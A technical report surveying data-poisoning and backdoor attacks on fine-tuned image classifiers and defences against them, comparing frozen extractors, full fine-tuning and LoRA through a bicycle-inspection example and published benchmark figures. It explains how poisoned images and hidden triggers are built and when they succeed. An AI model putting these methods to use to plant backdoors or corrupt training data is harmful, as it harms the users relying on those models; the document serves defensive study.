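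Training hardly moved the last layer's boundary in this experiment. It changed the early layers instead, which moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs and left the airplane's features among those of the other airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the poison exploits flaws in how the early layers extract features, and that training on a correctly labelled poison corrects those flaws, which counteracts the attacker's optimisation.

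To overcome this, they used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and blended a copy of the target into every one at 30% opacity, which they call a watermark. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It worked better on unusual targets. Of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, 70% were misclassified as frogs, compared with 53% of airplanes chosen at random.

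A rough calculation shows why the watermark and the variety of base images both matter. In the linear network that Kumar and colleagues analysed, one training step on a poison *p* moves the poison's features in proportion to p·p and the target's features in proportion to p·t. The calculation treats images as vectors of length 1 and assumes that unrelated images are perpendicular.

- With no watermark, *p* is nearly the same as *b*, so p·t is about zero. The poison moves back to its own category and the target stays put.
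- With one poison at 30% opacity, p = 0.3t + 0.7b. Then p·t = 0.3 and p·p = 0.58, and the target moves about half as far as the poison.
- With 50 such poisons from different bases, each one adds 0.3 to the target's movement, for a total of 15. A given poison gets 0.58 from itself and 0.09 from each of the other 49, for a total of about 5. The target moves three times as far as any poison.
- With 50 poisons from the same base, the target still moves only half as far as they do.

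This argument leaves out the nonlinearity of real networks and the clean airplanes in the training data, which pull the target the other way. But it agrees with experiments that removed one part of the attack at a time. The attack failed on the example target when it used only one base image, no watermark, or no feature matching.

These results show that the attack works differently when every layer trains, but they don't measure how much protection training every layer gives, because the 100% and the 60% come from different networks, datasets and numbers of categories. The second experiment also used the pretraining images for fine-tuning, which a real user would rarely do.

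The seller's practical obstacle is the number of photographs. Under a limit of five per seller, it would be hard to submit fifty photographs of good bicycles, each with a cracked frame faintly showing through. A reviewer who saw several side by side might well notice the pattern, though Shafahi and colleagues think someone who didn't know the target would probably miss it.

### Surrounding the target

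Feature collision depends on knowing the exact feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on a network the attacker cannot see. The attacker can train substitute networks on similar data, but a poison image that matches the target's features in one network probably won't match them in another. Requiring a match in several networks imposes thousands of conditions on each image, and optimisation tends to satisfy them by adding traces of the target to the poison. In one example, meant to get a fish classified as a hook, the shape of the fish was visible in the pictures of hooks.

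They replaced the match with a looser condition, which they call the convex polytope attack. The attacker makes several poisons whose features surround the target's, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j adding up to 1

When the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, a linear last layer gives the target the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If every poison scores above zero, the target does too. This holds for every linear classifier that classifies the poisons correctly.

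In the two-feature example, the seller could place one poison at (0, 1) and another at (2, 1). His cracked frame at (1, 1) is halfway between them, so any last layer that classifies both poisons as "sound" must also classify the frame as "sound". Because the poisons can be some distance from the frame, the attack can still work if the seller is somewhat wrong about the victim's features. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% on unseen networks after poisoning 1% of the training set.

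*Bullseye Polytope* improves on this by fixing all the weights at 1/k, which puts the target in the middle of the poisons instead of near an edge. It also drops the slowest step of the calculation. Making five poisons with the older method took about 17 hours on a graphics processor.

The paper tests last-layer training and full fine-tuning, with five poisons in a set of 500 images. It reports that the ordinary convex polytope attack succeeded 37% of the time on average against last-layer training, even with a shortened search, but less than 5% of the time against full fine-tuning. Part of this drop may come from the learning rate, which was a thousand times lower in the full fine-tuning runs.

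The protection shrank when the attacker built poisons that surround the target at several layers of the network at once, because enough of that arrangement survives training for the attack to work. The best version of the newer attack beat the convex polytope attack, upgraded in the same way, by 26.75 percentage points on average over eight networks, so its average success rate must have been at least 26.75%. In another test, with networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fully fine-tuned on photographs of cars, the newer attack succeeded 51% of the time and the convex polytope attack 34%.

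Both attacks rely on substitutes trained on the same data as the victim's extractor. When the substitutes were trained on entirely different images from the same collection, the attacks' success rates fell to 20–25%, even when the victim trained only the last layer.

*Bullseye Polytope* also gives a reason why many attacks fail. The fine-tuning data often contain genuine images of the target's category that are close to the target in feature space, and these help keep it correctly classified. The bicycle firm could therefore include plenty of photographs of cracked frames, not just of damaged bicycles in general. The worked example lacked this protection because no clean photograph was near (1, 1).

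The same fact makes a simple filter useful. For each training image, the filter finds the nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. It will discard a poisoned "sound" photograph surrounded by damaged bicycles. With five poisons among 500 images, using ten neighbours reduced the newer attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero and discarded about 26 images, 21 of them clean. With ten poisons, the filter needed about 22 neighbours.

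The filter fails when the poisons outnumber the genuine examples around the target. It also works badly if the target belongs to none of the model's categories. In a test with photographs of flowers as targets and a model that had no flower category, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with 50 neighbours.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Unlike the seller, the sticker dealer may arouse suspicion, because an employee could wonder why so many of the bicycles in his photographs have the sticker. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) avoids this problem by using feature collision to make poisoned images in which the trigger isn't visible.

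The attacker pastes the trigger on an image from the category he wants misclassified, then alters an image from the other category until its features match those of the first. For the dealer, this means altering photographs of good bicycles until they have the features of damaged bicycles with a yellow sticker. The altered photographs are correctly labelled and show no sticker. To make the trigger work on new images and in any position, the attack optimises a batch of poisons together, repeatedly matching them to different images with the trigger in random places.

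Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained only the last layer of AlexNet, using 800 clean images of each category and 100 poisons. Over ten random pairs, the poisoned model's average accuracy was 98.2% on clean images and 43.7% on images with the trigger, which covered less than 2% of the picture. A model trained without poison averaged 98.7% on images with the trigger.

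They also ran one of the few tests that change the number of trained layers and little else. The poisons in this test matched the features at the last convolutional layer, which comes before the network's three final layers. They trained only the last of these three layers in one model and all three in the other.

| Layers trained | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
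|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 98.4% | 50.4% |
| Last three layers | 98.3% | 64.6% |

Since there are only two categories, the trigger caused an error about half the time in the first model and about a third of the time in the second. Training more layers helped, but the variation across the ten pairs was larger than the difference (16 and 18 percentage points), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

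The convolutional layers were frozen in both models, so the features the attacker had matched didn't change. The extra layers could only learn to tell apart inputs that were already almost identical. Full fine-tuning would also train the layers below the match, which might help much more, as it did against the latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues. This experiment didn't test that.

Spectral signatures, a statistical filter that worked well against visible patches, mostly failed on these poisons. For each pair, Saha and colleagues gave the filter the category that contained the poison and had it discard 135 of the 900 images. It caught none of the 100 poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Discarding 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The features of these poisons overlapped with those of clean images, so few of them stood out.

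### The 2021 benchmark

Each attack described so far did well in a setting that its inventors chose. Schwarzschild and colleagues put six attacks through the same tests, choosing targets at random and limiting changes to any pixel to 8 out of 255. Two of the six have not yet appeared in this report. Witches' Brew alters the poisons so that the training steps they cause resemble the steps that would make the model misclassify the target. The clean-label backdoor attack makes images harder to classify by their content before adding a patch, so the model relies on the patch.

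In the transfer tests, the user freezes a pretrained extractor and trains a linear last layer. For CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning set has 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. The black-box attacker prepares the poisons on a different network. In the from-scratch tests, the user trains every layer from random weights. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, white-box | CIFAR-10, frozen, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, white-box | TinyImageNet, frozen, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
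|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whether the attacker has the extractor makes the most striking difference. Without it, the best attack's success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 10.5% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes. The fine-tuned models misclassified 20% to 25% of CIFAR-10 images, so two or three targets in a hundred would land in the attacker's category by chance.

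The attacker needs the network's exact weights, so knowing its architecture isn't enough either. *Bullseye Polytope* extends the benchmark with a victim that uses the same architecture as the attacker's network but different trained weights, and its attack succeeded against that victim only 10% of the time. A user could keep the exact weights from the attacker by fine-tuning the extractor privately on trusted photographs and then freezing it. The result would still be much closer to the public version than two separately trained networks are to each other, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to apply.

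A black-box attacker with more resources can also do better. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision with 250 poisons succeeded against unseen networks 17% of the time with one substitute network and 69% with several. But 250 poisons make up a tenth of the training set, as many images as one category contains. They regard even 25 as generous. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 category, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first hundred results.

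### How fragile the attacks are

Before building the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created each attack's original test, then changed one thing at a time. These are the success rates, in percent, for the two single-target attacks.

| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| Data normalisation and augmentation in pretraining | 42 | 37 |
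| The same, with the more common SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 |
| No pixel changes by more than 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4 | 16 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |

Most people who train image networks use augmentation, which means showing the network randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each training image. Here it cut the success rates of both attacks by at least half. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack with SGD, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

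The last row matters for attacks involving physical objects. An attack's success on one photograph is weak evidence that it would work on another photograph of the same object. If a mechanic at the firm photographed each bicycle, the seller would have to poison the sorter before the picture existed. If the seller uploads the picture himself, he can submit the exact file he prepared the attack for. The firm could mirror every uploaded photograph before classifying it, and an attacker who hadn't anticipated this would often fail.

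An attacker who expects the object to be photographed from different angles could aim at several pictures of it at once. *Bullseye Polytope* used five photographs of the same car from different angles to make its five poisons, and the trained model misclassified almost half of the photographs from angles the attacker hadn't used. That rate was more than 16 percentage points higher than when the attack aimed at a single picture.

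### Why the benchmark can't settle the number of layers

The "frozen" and "from scratch" columns differ in more than the number of layers trained, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training more layers. A from-scratch network has no pretrained weights for the attacker to study. On CIFAR-10 it also learns from 50,000 images instead of 2,500, with 500 poisons instead of 25, though the percentage of poison is the same. No column covers full fine-tuning, in which a user starts from a pretrained network and trains every layer on a small new dataset.

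In other figures from the same paper, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original test, which trained all the layers, and 22% of the time in the benchmark, which trained only the last layer. Training all the layers could explain the higher rate, but so could any of the other differences between the tests. The original test used an older network, visible distortions, twice as many poisons and no augmentation, and it fine-tuned on the data the network had already learned from.

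The average success rate is a poor guide to the risk to an individual target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark's attacks to try to make networks misclassify 100 images of planes as each of the other nine CIFAR-10 categories. They retrained a network from scratch eight times for each combination of image and category. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

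One study predicted, without running any attack, which targets would be easy. It trained clean models from many random starting points and counted how often they classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on average for images whose predicted category kept changing. For images that the models classified confidently throughout, the rate was as low as 47% for some of the attacker's chosen categories.

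Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. Easy targets matter more to the firm, because an attacker with several damaged bicycles can choose the one that already looks borderline. The benchmark picks its targets at random, so it may understate what such an attacker can achieve.

The same paper offers a measure that a user can compute from the model's weights alone. Take a photograph, compute the gradient that would push the model towards the wrong answer, and find the smallest single step along it that flips the prediction:

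δ = min{η > 0 : the model with weights w − ηg gives the wrong answer}

where *g* is that gradient. A small δ means that training would have to change little for the attack to succeed. The firm could compute δ for every bicycle the sorter calls "damaged", but the seller's bicycle would already be on the wrong side by then. It would be more useful to keep a version of the sorter trained only on trusted photographs, compute δ with that, and send the borderline bicycles to the mechanic.

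Overall, the evidence favours training more than the last layer when strangers supply the photographs, though the size of the advantage is unknown. The effects of keeping the exact base model secret and of using augmentation have been measured better, and neither is much of a burden for the firm. If the firm has already published the name of its base model and can't switch to another, the case for training every layer is stronger.

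### Triggers that survive full fine-tuning

Training every layer does not protect against backdoors in general. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label backdoor whose trigger comes from a formula, so the attacker can design it without the victim's data. The experimenters fine-tuned all the parameters of three ImageNet-pretrained networks on a poisoned set of 100 categories. Two of them, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-T, are much more modern designs than AlexNet.

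| Network | Success with the trigger as trained | Range across the three networks with a trigger 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 91.6% to 97.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 84.5% | as above |
| Swin-T | 79.2% | as above |

Clean accuracy was between 81% and 83%. The attacker can use the stronger trigger because he controls the images he submits later, and the training data needn't contain the trigger at that strength.

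The poisoned images contain the trigger, so full fine-tuning can build new features that detect it. Changing the early layers can therefore strengthen an ordinary trigger attack like this one, whereas it weakens feature collision, which depends on a match in a fixed feature space. The experiment didn't include a run that trained only the last layer, so it can't show how much freezing the earlier layers would have helped.

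### What a frozen extractor blocks

A study of federated transfer learning provides a contrasting example. A central server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it. Several organisations, such as hospitals, then train the classification layers together without sharing their data. Each sends its updated weights to the server, which combines them. Nobody else can inspect a participant's images or labels, so a dishonest participant has more freedom than the bicycle firm's sellers.

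*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten participants, one of them malicious, with a frozen ResNet-18 as the extractor. It tested four attacks with fixed triggers, such as small squares and watermarks, on four image datasets. None succeeded more than 5% of the time, because the frozen layers had not been trained to respond to these triggers and the malicious participant couldn't change them. An attack with a trainable trigger succeeded 10% to 31% of the time.

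Their own attack succeeded between 68.5% and 91.1% of the time, with clean accuracy within one percentage point of normal. It builds the trigger out of features the extractor already recognises. The attacker, who has the extractor and its public training data, optimises a patch until the gradient it produces resembles the gradient from genuine images of the target category. The attacker then uses a tool to find the most influential parts of an image and places the patch over them.

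The patch's position mattered a lot. In a separate test with more poison, a similar patch fixed in the corner of the image succeeded only 8% to 32% of the time, compared with 72% to 91% for the full method. But a patch that covers the main object and carries the features of another category might fool even an unpoisoned model, so some of the success may come from the patch itself and not from the poisoned training. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that very strong changes to an image make it harder to distinguish a backdoor from other attacks, and they test a less conspicuous version, which still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time.

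The setting also favours the attacker, because the public data and the participants' private data came from the same datasets and had the same categories. Because every run froze the convolutional layers, the study can't show whether training some of them would have stopped the new attack or made the simple triggers work again.

### The gap in tests on current encoders

People adapting an image model today often start from an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. Few published studies test these models against clean-label poisoning in the user's own data, and fewer vary how many layers the user trains. Much of the work on CLIP concerns attacks made before fine-tuning. For example, *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who plants image-caption pairs in CLIP's pretraining data, and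 Jin and colleagues study backdoors already inside the encoder.

The results on older networks probably carry over in part to these encoders. The argument about surrounding the target holds for any linear last layer on a frozen extractor, and the encoders' weights are public, so a white-box attacker is realistic. The number of poisons needed can't be inferred from the older results. These encoders separate many categories more cleanly than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which may leave fewer borderline targets. They also give good accuracy with their weights unchanged, so users have less reason to train the earlier layers.

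## Frozen features when an attacker wants to lower overall accuracy

The competitor who wants the sorter to fail on ordinary bicycles has a harder job than the cracked-frame seller. The seller needs the last layer to make only one exception, and 2,048 weights per category are enough for that. The competitor has to outweigh what the same layer learns from two thousand genuine photographs. Freezing the feature extractor seems to hinder the competitor, although it helps the seller.

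Lu and colleagues were the first to systematically study untargeted poisoning against clean, frozen extractors. They assume the attacker knows the extractor's weights, the training data and the training procedure, and can add poisoned images but can't alter the clean ones.

The extractor stays frozen in both of their settings, "fine-tuning" and "transfer learning". In the first, it is a ResNet-18 pretrained on the same CIFAR-10 images without their labels. In the second, it is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and not on CIFAR-10. Only the second setting resembles what the bicycle firm does.

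### Gradient cancelling

Their main attack comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker first chooses bad weights for the last layer by taking correctly trained weights and pushing them a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss.

He can't install these weights, but he can try to make training settle on them. Training settles where the gradient over the whole training set is zero. He therefore computes the gradient that the clean data would produce at the bad weights, and searches for poisoned examples that produce the opposite gradient:

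minimise ½ ‖g_clean(ω̂) + g_poison(ω̂)‖²

Here ω̂ stands for the bad weights, and each *g* is a sum over the examples in question.

Suppose the firm's extractor gives a single feature, which is +1 for damaged bicycles and −1 for sound ones. The last layer has one weight *w*, a positive score *wx* means "damaged", and the firm uses the standard logistic loss. The competitor aims for *w* = −0.01, which misclassifies every photograph. At that weight, each of the 2,000 genuine photographs pulls *w* upwards with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(−0.01)), or about 0.50. If he alters a photograph of a sound bicycle until its feature is 128, that photograph pulls *w* downwards with a strength of 128/(1 + e^(1.28)), or about 27.8, so about 36 such photographs cancel the pull of all 2,000.

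If the firm rejects any photograph whose feature lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the strongest remaining poison pushes with a strength just under 0.50, so the competitor needs slightly more than 2,000 photographs.

With 4,000 genuine photographs, the competitor would need 72 extreme ones instead of 36, so more clean photographs protect the firm. The poisoning rate is therefore a sensible measure of this threat, unlike for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

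Lu, Kamath and Yu prove that some bad weights are out of reach at a given poisoning rate, however extreme the poison. With two categories and logistic loss, the rate must be at least

τ = (ω̂ · ḡ) / 0.28

where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean data at ω̂. In the example, τ is 1.8% for w = −0.01, so 36 photographs is already the minimum. For w = −1, a more confidently wrong model, τ is about 260%. The result holds for any frozen extractor. It depends on the loss, though, and a model trained with squared error has no such threshold.

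### What 1,500 poisoned images achieved

Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, a rate of 3%. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Attack | Extractor trained on the same dataset (89.71% without poison) | New dataset (93.03% without poison) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weights written directly into the last layer | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values allowed | 29.54 | 39.35 |
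| Gradient cancelling, images must look normal | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | none to remove | 7.21 |

The large losses in the second row come from images that look like noise. Their values are about 100 times larger than those of clean images in the first setting and 290 times larger in the second, so a simple range check would catch them. Ordinary image files allow each pixel only 256 levels per colour and couldn't store these values, so the firm would be exposed only if it accepted data already converted to raw numbers.

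Most of the effect disappeared when the attacker had to keep values within the normal range and stay close to a real image. The loss in accuracy was 2.50 points, which is, in percentage terms, less than the 3% of data the attacker added.

A filter that doesn't look at pixel values also works. The same researchers tried Sever in *SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the conference's reviewers. Sever discards the examples whose gradients are the strongest outliers, and it cut the loss in accuracy from 29.54 points to 1.10. The researchers let it discard exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, a number a real user wouldn't know.

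The attack also depended on the attacker knowing the feature extractor. Images made for the ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 29.54 points with that extractor, but by only 6.23 points with a pretrained ResNet-50.

### Why features are easier to poison than images

The last layer takes only features as input, so the attacker can treat the features of the clean images as the dataset and search for poisoned features directly, without involving the deep network. The fourth row of the table shows that this works almost perfectly, and the poisoned features are only slightly larger than clean ones.

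But the attacker can't upload features to the firm, so they must find images that produce them. Lu and colleagues tried training a second network to turn features back into images, which lowered accuracy by only 4.22 points on the same dataset and 5.11 on the new one. Feature matching worked better. For each poisoned feature vector, the attacker picks the clean image whose features are nearest, then alters it as in feature collision, with the same penalty β.

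The 21.53-point loss on the new dataset was misleading because 181 of the 1,500 images had values outside the normal range. Without them, the loss was 7.21 points. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.05 raised the loss on the same dataset to 14.37 points, but this didn't help the attacker much because people could easily see the noise and Sever cut the loss to 3.39 points. With β = 0.25, Sever only cut the loss from 6.30 to 5.60 points, so this more modest attack is the greater concern.

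Lu and colleagues find it surprising that such small changes in features are hard to produce with normal-looking images, because tiny changes to an image can change its features dramatically. A likely reason is that the attacker needs particular features that may not belong to any natural image. The cracked-frame seller doesn't have this problem because he copies features from a real photograph.

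### Which tasks lose the most

The gap between the two settings doesn't show that a new dataset is riskier in itself. Lu and colleagues suggest that the change of dataset makes the last layer easier to poison, but the extractors also differed in size, pretraining method and number of features. Further tests at a 3% rate, all with extractors new to the data, give a wider picture:

| Extractor and task | Accuracy without poison | Points lost, gradient cancelling with normal-looking images | Points lost, feature matching with abnormal images removed |
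|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP image encoder, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, tumour detection in tissue slides | 79.12% | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The tumour task is the most like the firm's because it has two categories, images unlike those in ImageNet and only 5,000 clean examples. Only 150 poisoned images lowered accuracy on this task. The vision transformer's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, but its error rate rose more than sixfold, from 1.1% to 7.4%.

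Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, offer an explanation for such differences. At a 3% poisoning rate, the best attacks raised a linear classifier's error by 2.4 points when it told handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 31.9 points on a set of emails. Tasks resist poison when their categories lie far apart with little spread, and when the user's rules leave little room for extreme examples. For common losses, they prove that

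error ≤ L + ε · ℓ(S)

where L is the clean model's average loss on clean data, ε is the poisoning rate, and S is the widest gap in the clean model's scores between any two examples that the user would accept. The function ℓ gives the loss of an example on the wrong side by that much. With the hinge loss, ℓ(S) = 1 + S. If L = 0.05, ε = 0.03 and S = 4, no poison can push the error above 20%. If the user accepts anything and S is 200, the limit comes out above 6, which says nothing. This is a good argument for a range check on features as well as pixels.

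Better extractors separate categories more widely, so they should limit the damage from poisoning. In a small experiment with trucks and ships, Suya and colleagues found that the damage shrank steadily as they trained the extractor for longer, with a correlation of −0.98 between damage and separation. The gain seems to level off, since the vision transformer above is much more accurate than the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but lost nearly as much accuracy under attack. The tumour task probably has poorly separated features, since its accuracy is 79% where guessing gives 50%, and this may matter more than its unfamiliar images.

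A frozen extractor also makes it possible to guarantee predictions against limited poisoning. *FCert* (2024) describes a classifier that compares an input's features with those of a few labelled examples, and computes how many poisoned examples there can be without changing the prediction. The limit is exact, since one more poisoned example can be enough to cause an error.

### Unlearnable examples

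Some attackers can make small changes to the whole training set, often to protect their own pictures. A photographer might add faint noise to every image before publishing it, so that a model trained on the images without permission learns to link the noise to the labels and fails on ordinary pictures. Researchers call these altered images unlearnable examples. A marketplace that didn't want the firm to scrape its listings could do this to every bicycle photograph on its site.

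Lu and colleagues tested one such method, error-minimising noise, with three kinds of training. They took the figures for random starting weights from the method's original paper. Each cell gives accuracy after training on clean images and accuracy after training on perturbed ones.

| What the user trains | Extractor trained on the same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, from random weights | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
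| Every layer, from pretrained weights | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Last layer only, on pretrained weights | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

Much of the protection comes from the pretrained weights, which reduce the accuracy loss by 46 to 48 points even when every layer trains. Freezing the extractor reduces it by another 19 to 21 points. The last two rows start from the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of freezing. Freezing lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points in the first setting and 2.1 in the second, but raises accuracy on perturbed images by 13.4 and 19.1 points.

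*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts* had predicted that pretrained extractors would make such noise ineffective. It found that a linear classifier can separate the perturbations by label, so a network can learn this easy pattern instead of the image content.

Newer noise has overturned part of this result, and pretrained weights alone no longer protect a user who trains every layer. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) search for noise that makes a pretrained model classify any picture as a ship, add that noise to pictures of ships, and do the same for the other categories. After full fine-tuning of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on images with this noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.40%, where guessing would give 10%. It was 84.10% with clean images and 61.82% with error-minimising noise. Very heavy JPEG compression brought accuracy back to 68.08%, but ordinary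 compression hardly helped.

Accuracy also depends on which layers the user freezes. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, divided a ResNet-18 into four blocks. With one older kind of noise, accuracy was 79.27% when they froze the first two blocks and 12.41% when they froze the last two. They attribute the difference to the pretrained early layers, which respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images and damp the finer patterns that make up most of the noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) also found that a model resists the noise better when its early layers learn the content of the images.

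Wang, Ni and colleagues then designed noise that those early layers respond to much as they do to natural images. With only the earliest layers frozen, the noise limited accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 47% to 67% for seven older methods. The main experiments in both 2026 papers let the user train most or all of the network, so they don't show whether the new noise would also lower accuracy when the user trains only the last layer.

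### Why targeted poisoning gives the opposite result

*SaTML Rebuttal* reports that untargeted poisoning was less effective against a frozen extractor than against end-to-end training, and notes that Shafahi and colleagues found the reverse for targeted poisoning. It attributes the difference partly to the fact that a targeted attacker knows which input he wants misclassified and an untargeted one doesn't, and partly to the difficulty of finding normal-looking images that produce the features the attack needs.

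The number of examples on each side probably matters too. The firm has few photographs near the cracked frame, so there is little to counteract a single poisoned example there. To lower overall accuracy, an attacker has to move the boundary through the regions where the firm has the most photographs.

For unlearnable examples, the comparison from the same starting weights supports the claim that freezing helps. For a small amount of added poison, the evidence is indirect because the frozen and end-to-end models did not start from the same weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison, and gradient cancelling lowered its accuracy by 13.73 points. A frozen pretrained extractor lost more, 29.54 points, when the poisoned images were unrestricted. It lost less than the end-to-end model only when the poisoned images had to look normal.

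The firm therefore can't pick one setting that is best against both the seller and the competitor. But it has reason to give the seller more weight when choosing how many layers to train. The competitor would need 60 photographs to reach a 3% rate, which would take 12 accounts if each seller is limited to five photographs, and a routine accuracy test would reveal his success but not the seller's.

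## Choosing a low-rank adapter and its rank

LoRA falls between the frozen extractor and full fine-tuning. It changes the features, so poisoned photographs can alter them, but the change in each adapted weight matrix must be the product of two small matrices. If the bicycle firm trusts its base model but worries about the photographs, LoRA might help by making a backdoor harder to plant. The evidence mostly supports this, though nearly all of it comes from language models. The protection is partial, and LoRA may also increase the damage from wrong labels.

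### How one training example affects another

Liang and colleagues developed a theory of this trade-off. They replace M, their measure of training-time robustness, with a measure based on the neural tangent kernel.

The gradient of a network's output F for an input *x* is a list with one number per trainable parameter, which gives how much the output would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

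K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

Suppose the firm's software takes one training step on a photograph *x′*. The step moves the parameters along ∇F(*x′*), so the output for another photograph *x* changes in proportion to K(*x*, *x′*). If K is large, the label of *x′* also affects the output for *x*, whereas if K is zero, training on *x′* doesn't change that output.

The kernel K normally changes during training, but in a network with infinitely wide layers it stays at its starting value, so the analysis doesn't have to follow the training steps. Liang and colleagues average K over pairs of a clean example and its poisoned version, and treat a large average as a sign of low robustness.

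### What a low rank leaves out

They then assume that full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in only one layer. Write h(x) for the vector that enters this layer. Its own contribution to the kernel is

- h(x) · h(x′) under full fine-tuning
- (A h(x)) · (A h(x′)) under LoRA

B starts at zero, so it doesn't appear. In the first training step only B can change, and its input is A h(x) instead of h(x). The update therefore can't distinguish two inputs that A maps to the same *r* numbers. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and the rank is 8, A maps 1,016 of the 1,024 independent directions to zero.

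The kernel is also smaller along the other eight directions than under full fine-tuning. Standard software draws the entries of A with variance 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to the layer, so in a very wide layer the kernel along those directions is a third of the size. From this, Liang and colleagues conclude that poison generally disturbs the parameters less under LoRA. If the rank equalled *n* and the variance were 1/*n*, the two kernels would match on average.

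Liang and colleagues argue that a low rank makes gradients more alike, which hinders backdoor attacks but helps label flipping, although the smaller kernel alone would suggest that LoRA resists every attack. A backdoor attacker wants the gradients of clean and triggered inputs to be nearly perpendicular, so that the network can learn the wrong answer for triggered inputs without disturbing its answers for clean ones. Flipped labels do the most harm when gradients are similar, because the wrong labels then also affect correctly labelled examples.

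A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Take two perpendicular inputs to the layer, one produced by a yellow sticker and one by a cracked frame. Under full fine-tuning, their contribution to the kernel is zero. After multiplication by a random A with *r* rows, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√r in magnitude, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512. At rank 8, teaching the network about the sticker therefore disturbs its answers on cracked frames about a third as strongly, and training on the firm's correctly labelled photographs of cracked frames counteracts that change. A photograph with a flipped label causes the same interference, but in that case it harms the answers on clean photographs.

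### Gaps in the theory

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels change during training. A trains along with B after the first step, and one of its rows can align with the sticker. A single row can detect a fixed trigger, and a single column of B can push the answer towards "sound", so even a rank-1 adapter could hold a simple backdoor. The theory therefore describes how easily training finds the trigger, and it doesn't rule out a backdoor in a small adapter.

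Liang and colleagues extend their proofs to LoRA on every linear layer and to the attention blocks of language models, so the assumption that only one layer differs matters less.

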